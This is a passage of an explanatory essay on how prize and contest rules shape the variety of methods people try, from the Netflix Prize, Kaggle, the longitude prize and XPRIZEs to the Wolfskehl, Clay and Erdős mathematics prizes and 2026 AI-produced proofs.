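In 2012 Netflix said it had looked at the two best algorithms in BellKor's 2007 entry, matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*. It put both into use but never adopted the final blend. FlowingData's *why 1m netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company as saying that the extra accuracy of some newer methods it had tested did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then Netflix was also moving from DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people watched and had less need to predict star ratings.

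Some of the extra accuracy may not have existed outside the contest. *Discussing the Netflix Prize* (2009) points out that contestants knew the date of every rating they had to predict, and that many algorithms used it. A live service doesn't have that date, because it has to recommend a film before the customer has watched it. The withheld set also revealed which films each customer had gone on to rate, which a live service wouldn't know either. This information was valuable because people don't choose films at random.

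Sill is more positive, reporting that Netflix built many of the winning techniques into Cinematch and saw customer loyalty rise. The later years also produced better single models as well as bigger blends. One model from Pragmatic Theory scored 0.8713, matching BellKor's entire 2007 blend. Still, the two methods that Netflix singled out were in the first year's winning entry, and the next two years of work by some of the best people in the field improved the score by less than two percentage points. A member of The Ensemble wrote in a comment on *Netflix finishes (and starts)* that what Netflix would use and what the contest produced "became two different things entirely".

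A sponsor could try to fix this by choosing a better score. The same post suggests measuring whether customers pick the films a system recommends. This is difficult because customers can only pick from what they are shown, so Netflix would have had to show some of them random recommendations while collecting the data.

### Kaggle and leaderboard overfitting

According to University of Edinburgh course notes, Kaggle adopted much of the Netflix Prize's design, including the limit on submissions and the split between a public leaderboard and a private one that decides the prizes.

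The split is there because entrants can improve a public score without improving their model, which is called overfitting the leaderboard. Suppose the public test consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant submits 100 versions of a model. Each version has a true accuracy of 80 percent, and the versions make their mistakes independently. By luck alone, the best of them will score about 83 percent on the public test. That version's score will probably fall back to about 80 percent on the private data.

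Entrants sometimes tune their work to a contest's public leaderboard, which can leave them lower in the final ranking. In a 2014 contest, nearly 2,000 participants tried to pick out signs of the Higgs boson in simulated physics data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) recounts that the team leading the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards because human entries sometimes overfit the public ones.

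Substantial overfitting to public scores seems to be the exception. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of it. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a leaderboard that updates an entrant's score only when a new submission is clearly better than their previous best, which makes lucky guesses less useful. But on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, it produced rankings very close to Kaggle's own. The leading entries in that contest scored slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

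Public leaderboards may be reliable partly because the entries are so similar. In the example above, the entrant gained three points because the 100 versions made independent mistakes. If they had all made nearly the same mistakes, their scores would have been nearly the same, and picking the best would have gained almost nothing. But similar entries can also all do worse together if the private data differ from the public data in a way that hurts them, which would fit the collective drops in score that Burtch found.

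Kaggle entrants have converged on some tools, such as XGBoost, a program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* reports that XGBoost has grown in popularity since the Higgs contest and become one of the main tools on Kaggle. A shared tool is weaker evidence that entrants' ideas have converged than it may seem, because two entrants can both use XGBoost but give it very different information about the problem. If the important idea is in the choice of information, their entries belong to different families.

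### Do scores create a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that measured scores have narrowed the field of AI. They say that until the late 1980s, AI researchers mostly explored their own ideas and judged one another's work by peer review. Progress disappointed funders, and the US government pushed the field towards benchmarking, comparing methods by their accuracy on a fixed set of examples. This worked very well in some respects, as newcomers could contribute quickly and funders could see whether anything was improving. But Koch and Peterson think it also made research conservative and gave researchers little reason to explore anything but ever-larger deep-learning models.

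The argument is plausible because new methods often start out worse than old ones that many people have spent years refining. A researcher who needs a good score this year will refine the old method. One reader of *Netflix finishes (and starts)* expected that after the prize, reviewers of recommendation research would compare every new algorithm with the winning one, and new methods would never get the chance to mature.

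On the other hand, a score lets people win without persuading anyone that their idea is good. Pragmatic Theory, a team of two people with full-time jobs and no formal training in machine learning, was leading the Netflix Prize by March 2009. Funk didn't need a reviewer to approve of his method either. Deep learning also benefited from this. Many computer vision researchers were sceptical of neural networks until one won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

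In both the Netflix Prize and ImageNet, the score helped an unfashionable method gain recognition, then gave everyone else a reason to adopt it. So judging by a single score probably widens the range of people who can introduce an idea but narrows what the rest of the field tries afterwards. It is hard to tell from these cases how much the field narrows, because there is no record of what the same people would have tried under a different rule.

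The outsiders who benefit are also those whose ideas work quickly. Funk's method scored well almost immediately. Someone whose idea needed three years of development to beat nearest neighbours would have spent the whole Netflix Prize near the bottom of the leaderboard. Blending helped such ideas a little, because a weak model could still improve a strong team's entry, but this was possible only because film ratings are numbers that can be averaged.

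## What happens when entrants must demonstrate a stated performance?

Under a threshold rule, the sponsor names a result, such as landing a robot on the Moon, and pays for a demonstration of it by any method. The money can go to the first entrant to reach the target or to the best performer at a deadline. The second is more common, according to *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* (2026). Netflix set a 10 percent target but also ranked every entry by its error.

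A threshold rule lets the sponsor reward a method without having to understand it, which seems likely to attract varied approaches. But entrants usually have to pay to build something that works before they can win anything, and some approaches cost far more to demonstrate than others.

### The longitude prize

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator can work out a ship's longitude by comparing local time with the time at a known port. In 1714, it was difficult to know the port's time while at sea. Parliament noted in the act's preamble, reproduced in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act*, that several methods were already known to be "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice". Parliament therefore offered money for accuracy at sea.

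According to *The Longitude Reward*, a method would earn £10,000 if it was accurate to within one degree, £15,000 if within two-thirds of a degree, and £20,000 if within half a degree. The commissioners would pay half the reward once most of them agreed that the method worked up to 80 nautical miles from shore, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies.

Two families of approaches became serious contenders:

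- Clocks. A ship could carry a clock set to the time at the port. Half a degree of longitude corresponds to two minutes, so on a six-week voyage the clock could gain or lose only about three seconds a day.
- Lunar distances. The Moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour. A navigator could measure the angle between the Moon and a star, then look up the time at which an observer at the port would see that angle. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the angle would put the longitude out by about half a degree.

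Parliament set a target for finding longitude at sea that either clocks or lunar distances might reach, and people worked on both methods for decades. A clock could fail because of heat or the ship's motion, and lunar distances required clear skies, good tables and long calculations.

The Act also required the method to be practicable and useful at sea, which was much harder to judge than accuracy. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, John Harrison's fourth timekeeper gave the longitude to well within half a degree. The commissioners doubted that one accurate watch counted as a method, since nobody knew whether other makers could copy it. In 1765 Parliament made half the reward depend on Harrison explaining how the watch worked, and the rest on further proof that others could make it. Harrison felt cheated, and some of the commissioners favoured lunar distances, but the commissioners' doubt was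 reasonable because a single watch would not have helped the rest of the navy.

The replacement Act of 1774 halved the rewards, described the trials for timekeepers in great detail and set aside £5,000 for improving lunar tables, according to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks. Parliament had moved from an open target to separate tests and payments for methods it already knew.

### The Ansari X Prize

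The X Prize Foundation, an American nonprofit, announced its $10 million spaceflight prize in 1996. The craft had to be reusable and reach 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, explains that it could fly with only a pilot if it had room for two passengers and carried weight equivalent to theirs, and that at least 90 percent of the team's funding had to be private. The rules didn't specify how the craft should be powered, take off or land.

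Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered, and their plans differed in basic ways:

| Team | Way up | Way down |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled Composites (US) | Rocket plane dropped from a carrier aircraft | Folding wings to slow the fall, then a glide to a runway |
| Canadian Arrow (Canada) | Two-stage rocket modelled on the German V-2 | Parachutes, into water |
| da Vinci Project (Canada) | Rocket released from a helium balloon | Parachute |
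| Armadillo Aerospace (US) | Single-stage rocket from the ground | Vertical landing on its engine |
| Bristol Spaceplanes (UK) | Jet engines from a runway, then a rocket | Runway |

Setting the target below orbit probably helped. Lifting a kilogram to 100 kilometres takes about 1 megajoule, but a kilogram in orbit also needs about 30 megajoules to reach orbital speed. A craft that only goes up and comes down therefore has far less energy to lose on its return. The winner's folding wings made it fall like a shuttlecock, which worked at these speeds but wouldn't have protected it from the heat of a return from orbit. If the foundation had asked for an orbital flight, most of these designs would have been useless.

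An organiser told Kay that the foundation also chose a purse large enough to interest the space community but not so large that traditional aerospace companies would want it. According to Challenge Works's summary of Kay's study, 18 of the 26 teams came from outside the industry. Many cared more about publicity, credibility and personal fulfilment than about the money.

The craft that flew were much less varied. Kay reports that three teams carried out some kind of test flight, two scheduled an attempt at the prize, and only Scaled Composites made one. It won in October 2004 after spending about $30 million. Because the prize went to the first team to succeed, the contest ended there, and nobody found out whether the balloon launch would have worked. A sponsor who wanted to compare the 26 approaches would have learned very little about any except the winner's.

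Some of the variety may also have existed without the prize. Kay concluded that the Ansari X Prize sped up research already under way, while a smaller NASA contest, the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, prompted new work in a field with no active projects.

### More detailed targets

The Lunar Lander Challenge, which ran from 2006 to 2009, had much narrower rules. Entrants had to build a rocket-powered vehicle that took off and landed vertically, and fly it under conditions resembling a flight on the Moon. These rules excluded balloons, winged craft and parachute landings, but the task was far cheaper. Masten Space Systems spent about $2.5 million and won $1.15 million. Only 12 teams took part over the four years, but most flew a vehicle.

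Kay concludes that vague targets encourage diverse approaches, and that detailed specifications focus effort "at the cost of less diversity and creativity". This is plausible, but the two contests are a weak test of it. The Ansari X Prize also had a larger purse, allowed foreign teams and gave teams eight years to compete. The first Lunar Lander event took place about four months after the announcement, so entrants had little time to try anything radical. Narrow rules also didn't eliminate unusual ideas. Some entrants were software developers whose ways of working differed from normal aerospace practice.

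The Progressive Automotive X Prize shows how a simple target can lead to detailed rules. The X Prize Foundation wanted cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol (100 MPGe), whatever fuel they used. It also wanted cars that people would buy and factories could build. Murray, Stern and colleagues, who studied the contest, found that the specifications were hard to settle because the foundation had to balance the measurable goal of efficiency with goals such as desirability.

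The organisers turned desirability into a list of features. An early version of the rules, reported by Automotive Fleet, required mainstream cars to have:

- at least four seats and four wheels
- climate control, an audio system and 10 cubic feet of cargo space
- acceleration to 60 miles an hour in under 12 seconds
- a top speed of at least 100 miles an hour and a range of 200 miles

An alternative class allowed smaller vehicles. Machine Design's *Lightweight, Aerodynamic, Efficient Designs Win Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize* reports that these vehicles needed a range of only 100 miles.

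The 200-mile range requirement in the mainstream class seems to have influenced which engines could win. That class's $5 million prize went to Edison2, whose Very Light Car burned an ethanol blend in a small combustion engine. Two battery-electric vehicles shared the $5 million for the alternative class. At the time, a battery that could take four people 200 miles was heavy and expensive, so the mainstream rule put electric cars at a disadvantage even though it didn't mention them. Three winners are too few to prove this effect, but the weight and expense of batteries give reason to expect it.

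The winners differed in how they stored energy, but all were light and aerodynamic. This similarity probably had more to do with physics than with the list of features. A car at steady speed uses most of its energy to overcome air resistance and rolling resistance, which rises with weight. Almost any vehicle that could reach 100 MPGe with the technology of 2010 had to keep at least one of these low. In the mainstream class, the only two cars that qualified for the finals were both versions of Edison2's design.

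The rules also changed during the contest. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) says the organisers planned one class and one race, then split the field into two divisions and added two more races. *Governing Innovation Prizes* (Burstein and Murray, 2014) explains that new technology had made some rules obsolete and some entries impossible to compare. Competitors complained that the goal was changing. But the separate division kept a different kind of design in the contest, because a two-seat electric vehicle could not have won as a mainstream car.

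The contest attracted a wide range of people. Its 111 teams, which entered 136 vehicles, included families, students, racing enthusiasts and start-ups. Campbell, in *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, found that 35 percent of the teams had not existed before. Of the teams that already existed, 17 percent had not worked on vehicles. PBS's *The Automotive X Prize* reports that fewer than 30 teams remained by the final rounds in 2010.

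### How cost and deadlines thin the field

A simple calculation shows why an open rule can still favour some approaches. Suppose a winner gets a purse *P* and other benefits worth *V*, such as publicity and future contracts. An entrant has a probability *p* of winning and must spend *C* on the demonstration. Entering is worthwhile if

*p*(*P* + *V*) > *C*

If the purse and the other benefits of winning are worth $10 million each and an entrant has a one-in-four chance of winning, the expected reward is $5 million. An approach that costs $3 million to demonstrate will attract entrants, but one that costs $8 million won't, even if it would work much better at full scale. Doubling the purse would raise the expected reward to only $7.5 million, still less than the $8 million cost. Entrants who also value taking part may compete anyway, which helps explain why three teams in the automotive contest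 each spent more than they could have won.

The National Academies also argue that a goal far from existing capabilities and markets needs a larger prize because it costs more to attempt. Kay reports that some experts recommend a purse of a quarter to a third of the expected research cost, assuming other benefits cover the rest. The Ansari purse was a third of what the winner spent.

The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, was much less generous relative to its difficulty. It offered $20 million to the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video, with another $10 million in smaller prizes. Teams could choose how to cover the distance. Some planned to use a rover, while SpaceIL, an Israeli nonprofit, planned for its lander to take off again and hop.

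About 30 teams entered the Google Lunar X Prize, but each needed a rocket launch, which few could afford. By early 2017, five teams with launch contracts remained. One of them, the Japanese team Hakuto, had arranged to send its rover on the lander of an Indian competitor, TeamIndus. Sharing a lander saved money but meant that one failure could end both attempts. The organisers extended the deadline several times, and the contest ended in March 2018 with no winner.

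SpaceIL, the team that came closest to winning the Lunar X Prize, would still have failed with a little more time. Its lander crashed on the Moon in April 2019, after the project had spent about $100 million, five times the main prize. In March 2025 the American company Firefly Aerospace landed successfully under a NASA contract worth about $100 million. Firefly had a customer before it flew, whereas a Lunar X Prize team had to persuade investors and donors to pay for an attempt that might earn nothing.

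This need for outside money also affects which methods are tried. Kay's project report in Grantome, a database of research grants, calls the link between research and fundraising the most remarkable feature of these contests, and says that fundraising can constrain what teams do. Investors have preferences about methods even if the sponsor does not, so an unfamiliar approach that the rules allow can still fail because nobody will finance the demonstration.

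### XPRIZE Carbon Removal

XPRIZE Carbon Removal, which opened in 2021 and announced its winners in April 2025, offered $100 million from Elon Musk's foundation. Teams had to remove at least 1,000 net tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and store it for at least a century. They were also judged on their future prospects, as they had to estimate their costs at a million tonnes a year and present a credible route to removing billions of tonnes.

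The organisers welcomed approaches using air, oceans, land or rocks. More than 1,300 teams signed up, and 20 became finalists in 2024. The four largest awards went to:

| Winner | Award | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mati Carbon | $50 million | Spreads crushed basalt on farmland, where it reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater |
| NetZero | $15 million | Heats crop waste to make biochar, a stable form of charcoal, and adds it to soil |
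| Vaulted Deep | $8 million | Injects organic waste deep underground |
| UNDO | $5 million | Spreads crushed rock on farmland |

Two of the four used essentially the same idea. None of the four captured carbon dioxide from the air with machines or removed it through seawater. XPRIZE gave special awards of $1 million each to two teams that used these methods but had not removed 1,000 tonnes in time. Project Hajar combines air capture with storage in rock, and Planetary adds alkaline material to the ocean.

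The requirement was the same for everyone, but meeting it was much harder with some methods. Air contains about 0.75 grams of carbon dioxide per cubic metre, so even a machine that caught all of it would have to process about 1.3 billion cubic metres to collect 1,000 tonnes. A team also has to design and build a plant before it can collect any. Crushed rock and crop waste are already available, and farmers have equipment for spreading them. Ocean projects often need permits, and the extra carbon dioxide absorbed by the sea is hard to measure.

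The requirement to store carbon for a century put forests at a disadvantage for a different reason: fire or logging can release their carbon much sooner. This exclusion seems easier to defend, because a sponsor who wants long-lasting removal has good reason to reject temporary storage, whatever its cost. The 1,000-tonne requirement, by contrast, tested whether a method could reach a moderate scale by 2025, which is only loosely related to whether it could remove a billion tonnes cheaply by 2050.

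There is still a reasonable case for the requirement, because many appealing plans for carbon removal never became working projects, and a funder who paid for plans alone would have had trouble telling which ones would work. But judges couldn't measure the result directly. Crushed rock takes up carbon dioxide slowly across many fields, so they had to rely on samples and models to decide how many tonnes a team had removed. The longitude commissioners faced a similar problem when they had to decide what made a method practicable.

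### How much variety remains at the demonstration

Most of these contests lost the great majority of their entrants before the final test:

| Contest | Entered | Reached a late stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize | 26 teams | 3 made test flights | 1 winner |
| Google Lunar X Prize | About 30 teams | 5 had launch contracts | No winner |
| Progressive Automotive X Prize | 111 teams | Fewer than 30 in the final rounds | 3 winners |
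| XPRIZE Carbon Removal | More than 1,300 teams | 20 finalists | 4 main winners |

These figures exaggerate how much variety was lost. Signing up takes little effort, and some teams probably never had a workable idea. Losing 100 teams with the same design would also reduce variety less than losing the only team with a different one. Measuring the loss would require sorting the entries into families at each stage, as Boudreau and Lakhani did for the finished programs in the genomics contest.

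The cases suggest that leaving the method open has a large effect on what people propose and a much smaller effect on what they demonstrate. The effect carries through to demonstrations best when the different approaches cost roughly the same to test. When they don't, the approaches that remain are likely to be those that are cheap at the required scale, can use existing equipment or have a wealthy backer. For example, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for Scaled Composites' spacecraft.

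A sponsor can reduce this bias by paying some of the costs in advance. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles. It offered 11 qualified teams up to $1 million each, depending on performance. Kay reports that the money helped some of the best performers, especially smaller teams, stay in the contest. Six vehicles completed the course.

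But DARPA had to choose which teams to support before it knew whose vehicle would work. In the Urban Challenge, it asked applicants for technical papers and videos, visited their workplaces, and cut the field from 89 teams to 11 before the final event. Advance funding lets teams try expensive approaches, but the sponsor must judge which ones look promising, much as it would when awarding a grant.

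## What happens when only a proof or a disproof counts?

A mathematician doesn't need a rocket or a factory to work on a famous problem, so the costs that eliminated most XPRIZE teams hardly matter in a contest for a proof. A proof is an argument in which every step follows logically from earlier ones, and a disproof is a proof that a statement is false. Entrants can use ideas from any branch of mathematics, because the judges only have to check the steps.

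Contests that accept only a proof or a disproof reward partial progress much less than Netflix did when it paid BellKor a Progress Prize for a score that fell short of the main target. A proof with a gap that nobody can fill wins nothing, and neither does a complete proof of half the statement. Someone who wants the money therefore has little reason to work on an idea that would only help somebody else finish.

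### The Wolfskehl Prize

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in about 1637 and left no general proof. Paul Wolfskehl, a German doctor who had taken up mathematics, left 100,000 marks in his will for whoever first proved it. A counterexample alone would have earned nothing. The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen announced the prize in 1908. The proof had to appear in print, the Society would then wait at least two years before paying, and the offer would expire in September 2007.

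In the first year of the Wolfskehl Prize, offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people sent in 621 attempts. Edmund Landau, a professor at Göttingen, had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first error, and gave them to his students to fill in. Three or four attempts a month were still arriving in the 1970s, when F. Schlichting, who dealt with them at Göttingen, reported that most used methods taught in schools.

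The Wolfskehl Prize terms allowed any method, yet most entries seem to have used a narrow range of approaches. This probably had more to do with who entered than with the rule. Anyone can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, the prize was large and trying cost nothing, so the contest attracted people who knew only elementary methods.

The proof that finally won came from a different direction:

1. In the 1950s, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura developed the conjecture that every elliptic curve is modular. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and it is modular if it matches a certain kind of highly symmetric function.
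2. In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ to Fermat's equation would produce a very strange elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which could not be modular. Ken Ribet proved this in 1986, building on work by Jean-Pierre Serre.
3. Andrew Wiles then proved the conjecture for a class of curves that includes Frey's. Such a curve would have to be both modular and not modular, so it cannot exist, and neither can the solution.

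Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, but reviewers found a serious gap that he and Richard Taylor did not repair until September 1994. He collected the prize in 1997, by which time inflation and currency reforms had reduced it to about 75,000 marks.

Taniyama and Shimura were not working on Fermat's equation, and neither Frey's suggestion nor Ribet's theorem could have won Wolfskehl's money. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers to confirm Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to 4 million, but this did not qualify for the prize either. Wiles had wanted to prove the theorem since childhood and began serious work when he heard of Ribet's result, so the prize probably had little influence on him. The varied ideas that mattered came from university research with other aims, and a record of the prize's entries would have missed almost all of them.

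### The Clay rules

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. Its current rules, in the *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), require publication and a wait of at least two years, as Wolfskehl's did. The solution must also win general acceptance among mathematicians. If it does, the institute can appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine it in detail.

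Clay accepts no submissions. It expects a plausible solution to such a well-known problem to be "effectively unmissable", so it leaves the sorting to journals and other mathematicians. Clay avoids most of the work that Göttingen had to do, though journal editors presumably do some of it instead.

Clay can relax its journal publication requirement if experts advise it that a solution is probably correct. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Clay awarded him the prize in 2010, but he turned it down, saying Richard Hamilton, whose method he had completed, had contributed just as much.

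The rules now allow Clay to share a prize with the author of earlier work if the solution depends crucially on it. If the Wolfskehl prize had included a similar rule, Ribet might have received some of the money. But no one can receive a share until someone solves the problem, and two results from 2026 show how much work can go unrewarded until then.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread out. The function's important zeros all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page proof that none has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that until then nobody had been able to exclude more than a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The mathematician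 Frank Calegari thought that nobody had imagined proving this much without proving the whole hypothesis. The proof doesn't qualify for a Clay prize, because the rules require a complete solution.

The Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium Prize problem from particle physics, has two parts. A solver must construct a certain kind of quantum theory and then show that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above empty space. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's AI produced a construction and a group of specialists assessed it, but the mass gap remains open. The construction is half of the problem and has earned no prize money so far.

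Clay treats counterexamples differently depending on the problem. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, it judges an answer in either direction under its standard procedure. For the other five, the award depends on how much of the problem the counterexample settles. If it effectively resolves the question, its author can win the $1 million prize. If the problem survives after being reworded or losing a special case, Clay can pay a small award from other funds and keep the prize open.

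Clay's reluctance to pay $1 million for a trivial exception to a conjecture seems sensible, because the person who writes the conjecture down can easily overlook one. But Clay then has to decide what the problem was really about, so a solver who looks for exceptions can't know in advance how much Clay would pay for one.

### Different prices for different answers

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, offered cash for solutions to many of his problems, usually between $25 and a few thousand dollars. Some of his offers depended on the answer.

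One of Erdős's prizes concerned Ramsey numbers. R(k) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either k people who all know one another or k people who are all strangers. R(3) is 6, and the numbers grow roughly exponentially. Erdős wanted to know whether the kth root of R(k) approaches a fixed value as k increases. He offered $100 for a proof that it does and $1,000 for a proof that it doesn't, and called the larger offer a joke because he was certain that it does.

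Unequal prizes like these could still change what people try. Suppose a mathematician believes with probability *p* that the statement is true, and would be equally likely to find the proof or the disproof, whichever exists. Leaving out that shared chance of success, working on the proof is worth 100*p* and working on the disproof is worth 1000(1 − *p*). The disproof is the better choice whenever *p* is below 10/11, or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 if the prizes were equal. A sponsor who worries that everybody is trying to prove the same statement could get some of them to look for a disproof by paying more for it. This also solves the problem in the two-approach example, where B was too unlikely to work to attract anyone for the same prize as A.

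Paul Erdős and John Selfridge also offered prizes for opposite answers to a question about covering systems. A covering system is a finite list of arithmetic progressions, all with different steps greater than 1, that together include every whole number. For example, every whole number is a multiple of 2, a multiple of 3, or leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, 5 on division by 6, or 7 on division by 12. Erdős believed that a covering system with only odd steps exists, and offered $25 for a proof that none does. Selfridge believed that none exists, and offered $300, later raised to $2,000, for an explicit example. Each offered money only for the answer he did not expect, and neither offered any for an indirect proof, which would show that such a system exists without giving an example.

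It is hard to say how much this affected people's choices, because the sums were small and many winners framed Erdős's cheques instead of cashing them. Mathematicians probably treated the amounts as his estimate of how hard each problem was.

Erdős also worded some problems badly. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones. Under a proof rule, this interpretation is part of the judging, because a solver who takes the wording literally may find an easy answer to a question Erdős didn't intend.

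The Beal Prize pays the same amount for a proof or a counterexample. Andrew Beal, a Texas banker, conjectured that if Aˣ + Bʸ = Cᶻ, where all six letters stand for positive whole numbers and the exponents are greater than 2, then A, B and C share a prime factor. For instance, 3³ + 6³ = 3⁵, and all three bases are divisible by 3. Beal offered $5,000 in 1997 and had raised the prize to $1 million by 2013.

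Paying for a counterexample makes a computer search a reasonable way to compete. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, checked every case of the Beal conjecture with bases up to 250,000 and exponents up to 7 and found no counterexample. Anyone with a laptop could verify a counterexample by multiplication, whereas experts might need a year to check a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem would have suited the same kind of search, but the Wolfskehl Prize offered no money for a counterexample.

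### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν measures how sticky the fluid is, and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its velocity can become infinite somewhere after a finite time. They call this second possibility blowup or breakdown.

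Charles Fefferman wrote the official description for Clay. A solver can win by proving any one of four claims:

| | Fluid filling all of space | Fluid in a pattern that repeats in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| The flow always stays smooth, with no outside force | A | B |
| Some flow breaks down, with a smooth outside force allowed | C | D |

Claims A and C could both have been true, because C is easier to satisfy than the opposite of A. The opposite of A is that some flow breaks down with no outside force, while C lets the solver choose a force as well as the starting flow. If fluids always stay smooth without an outside force, but a well-chosen force can make one break down, two people could have proved unrelated theorems and each solved the same Millennium problem.

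Being able to choose the force helps a great deal. Someone can invent a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for *f*, the force needed to produce that flow. This force will normally become infinite too, so the solver has to design a flow whose infinite parts cancel, leaving a smooth force. In the unforced problem, *f* must be exactly zero, so everything has to cancel.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* attributes it to 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians. The solution established C and D using a nonzero force. Scientific American calls forcing "the often-ignored piece of the Clay problem".

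Accounts differ on how OpenAI came to work on the forced version. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to obtain a result that Scientific American describes as a key step towards the solution. They were trying to make the barely readable proof clear to other people. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard rumours of this and then concentrated on the forced version. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

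In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own proof, which shows blowup with no outside force. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists it among the year's main results. Their theorem is stronger because it answers the question about undisturbed fluids, and it also fits the official wording because a force of zero is smooth.

If Fefferman had required the external force *f* to be zero in all four claims, OpenAI's September proof would have been partial progress and would not have qualified. The wording therefore determined which theorem was enough, but it is less clear that it determined what people worked on, at least before 2026. The easier option of a nonzero force had been in the official description for 26 years, and most specialists ignored it, presumably because they cared more about fluids with no external force than about the million dollars.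 A loose condition in a judging rule may do little harm while entrants share the sponsor's real interest, but start to matter when someone enters mainly to be first.

### Correct but not yet understood

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, said the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". Clay has not decided whether to award a prize. Even if a qualifying journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, the two-year rule would have prevented payment before September 2028.

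Clay will also have to decide who gets the credit. Its rules allow it to pay one person or divide the money among several solvers, but the September paper's author is a company. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges the paper as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models. The clause on earlier work could also matter if Clay concludes that one proof depended on ideas in another.

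On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. MathWorld reports that the maintainers of Lean and its library independently verified it the next day. This test of correctness is far stricter than any available to Wolfskehl's judges. Requiring a Lean proof would have eliminated nearly all 621 of the first-year entries without anyone having to read them.

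The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) concedes that the rules predate modern proof checking, but holds to the two principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute expects it to be hard to reach a rigorous human understanding of the Riemann proof.

This requirement probably affects how entrants approach the problem. If a sponsor paid for any proof that passed a computer check, entrants would have no reason to prefer a short argument with a clear idea to millions of lines that nobody can follow. Clay's rule gives them a reason, although a solver could publish the long version first and leave the explanation to others.

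Computer checking doesn't remove the difficulty with wording either. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as typed, but a person still has to check that it is the intended one. For OpenAI's October result on the zeta function, Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition, so there is little room for a mismatch. A problem with a longer definition, such as Navier–Stokes, needs more care.

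### Do AI solvers favour counterexamples?

Another possible explanation for the Navier–Stokes case is that AI systems are better at disproofs than at proofs. If so, a sponsor who paid equally for both would receive mostly disproofs from AI-assisted entrants, whatever the wording.

In August 2026, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI could prove difficult theorems, but that almost all of its most famous results were counterexamples. His list included counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture, as well as a non-sofic group, a long-sought object in group theory.

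Later counts don't support the idea. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report that 78 of the 372 results in the collection OpenAI released in October, or 21 percent, are counterexamples.

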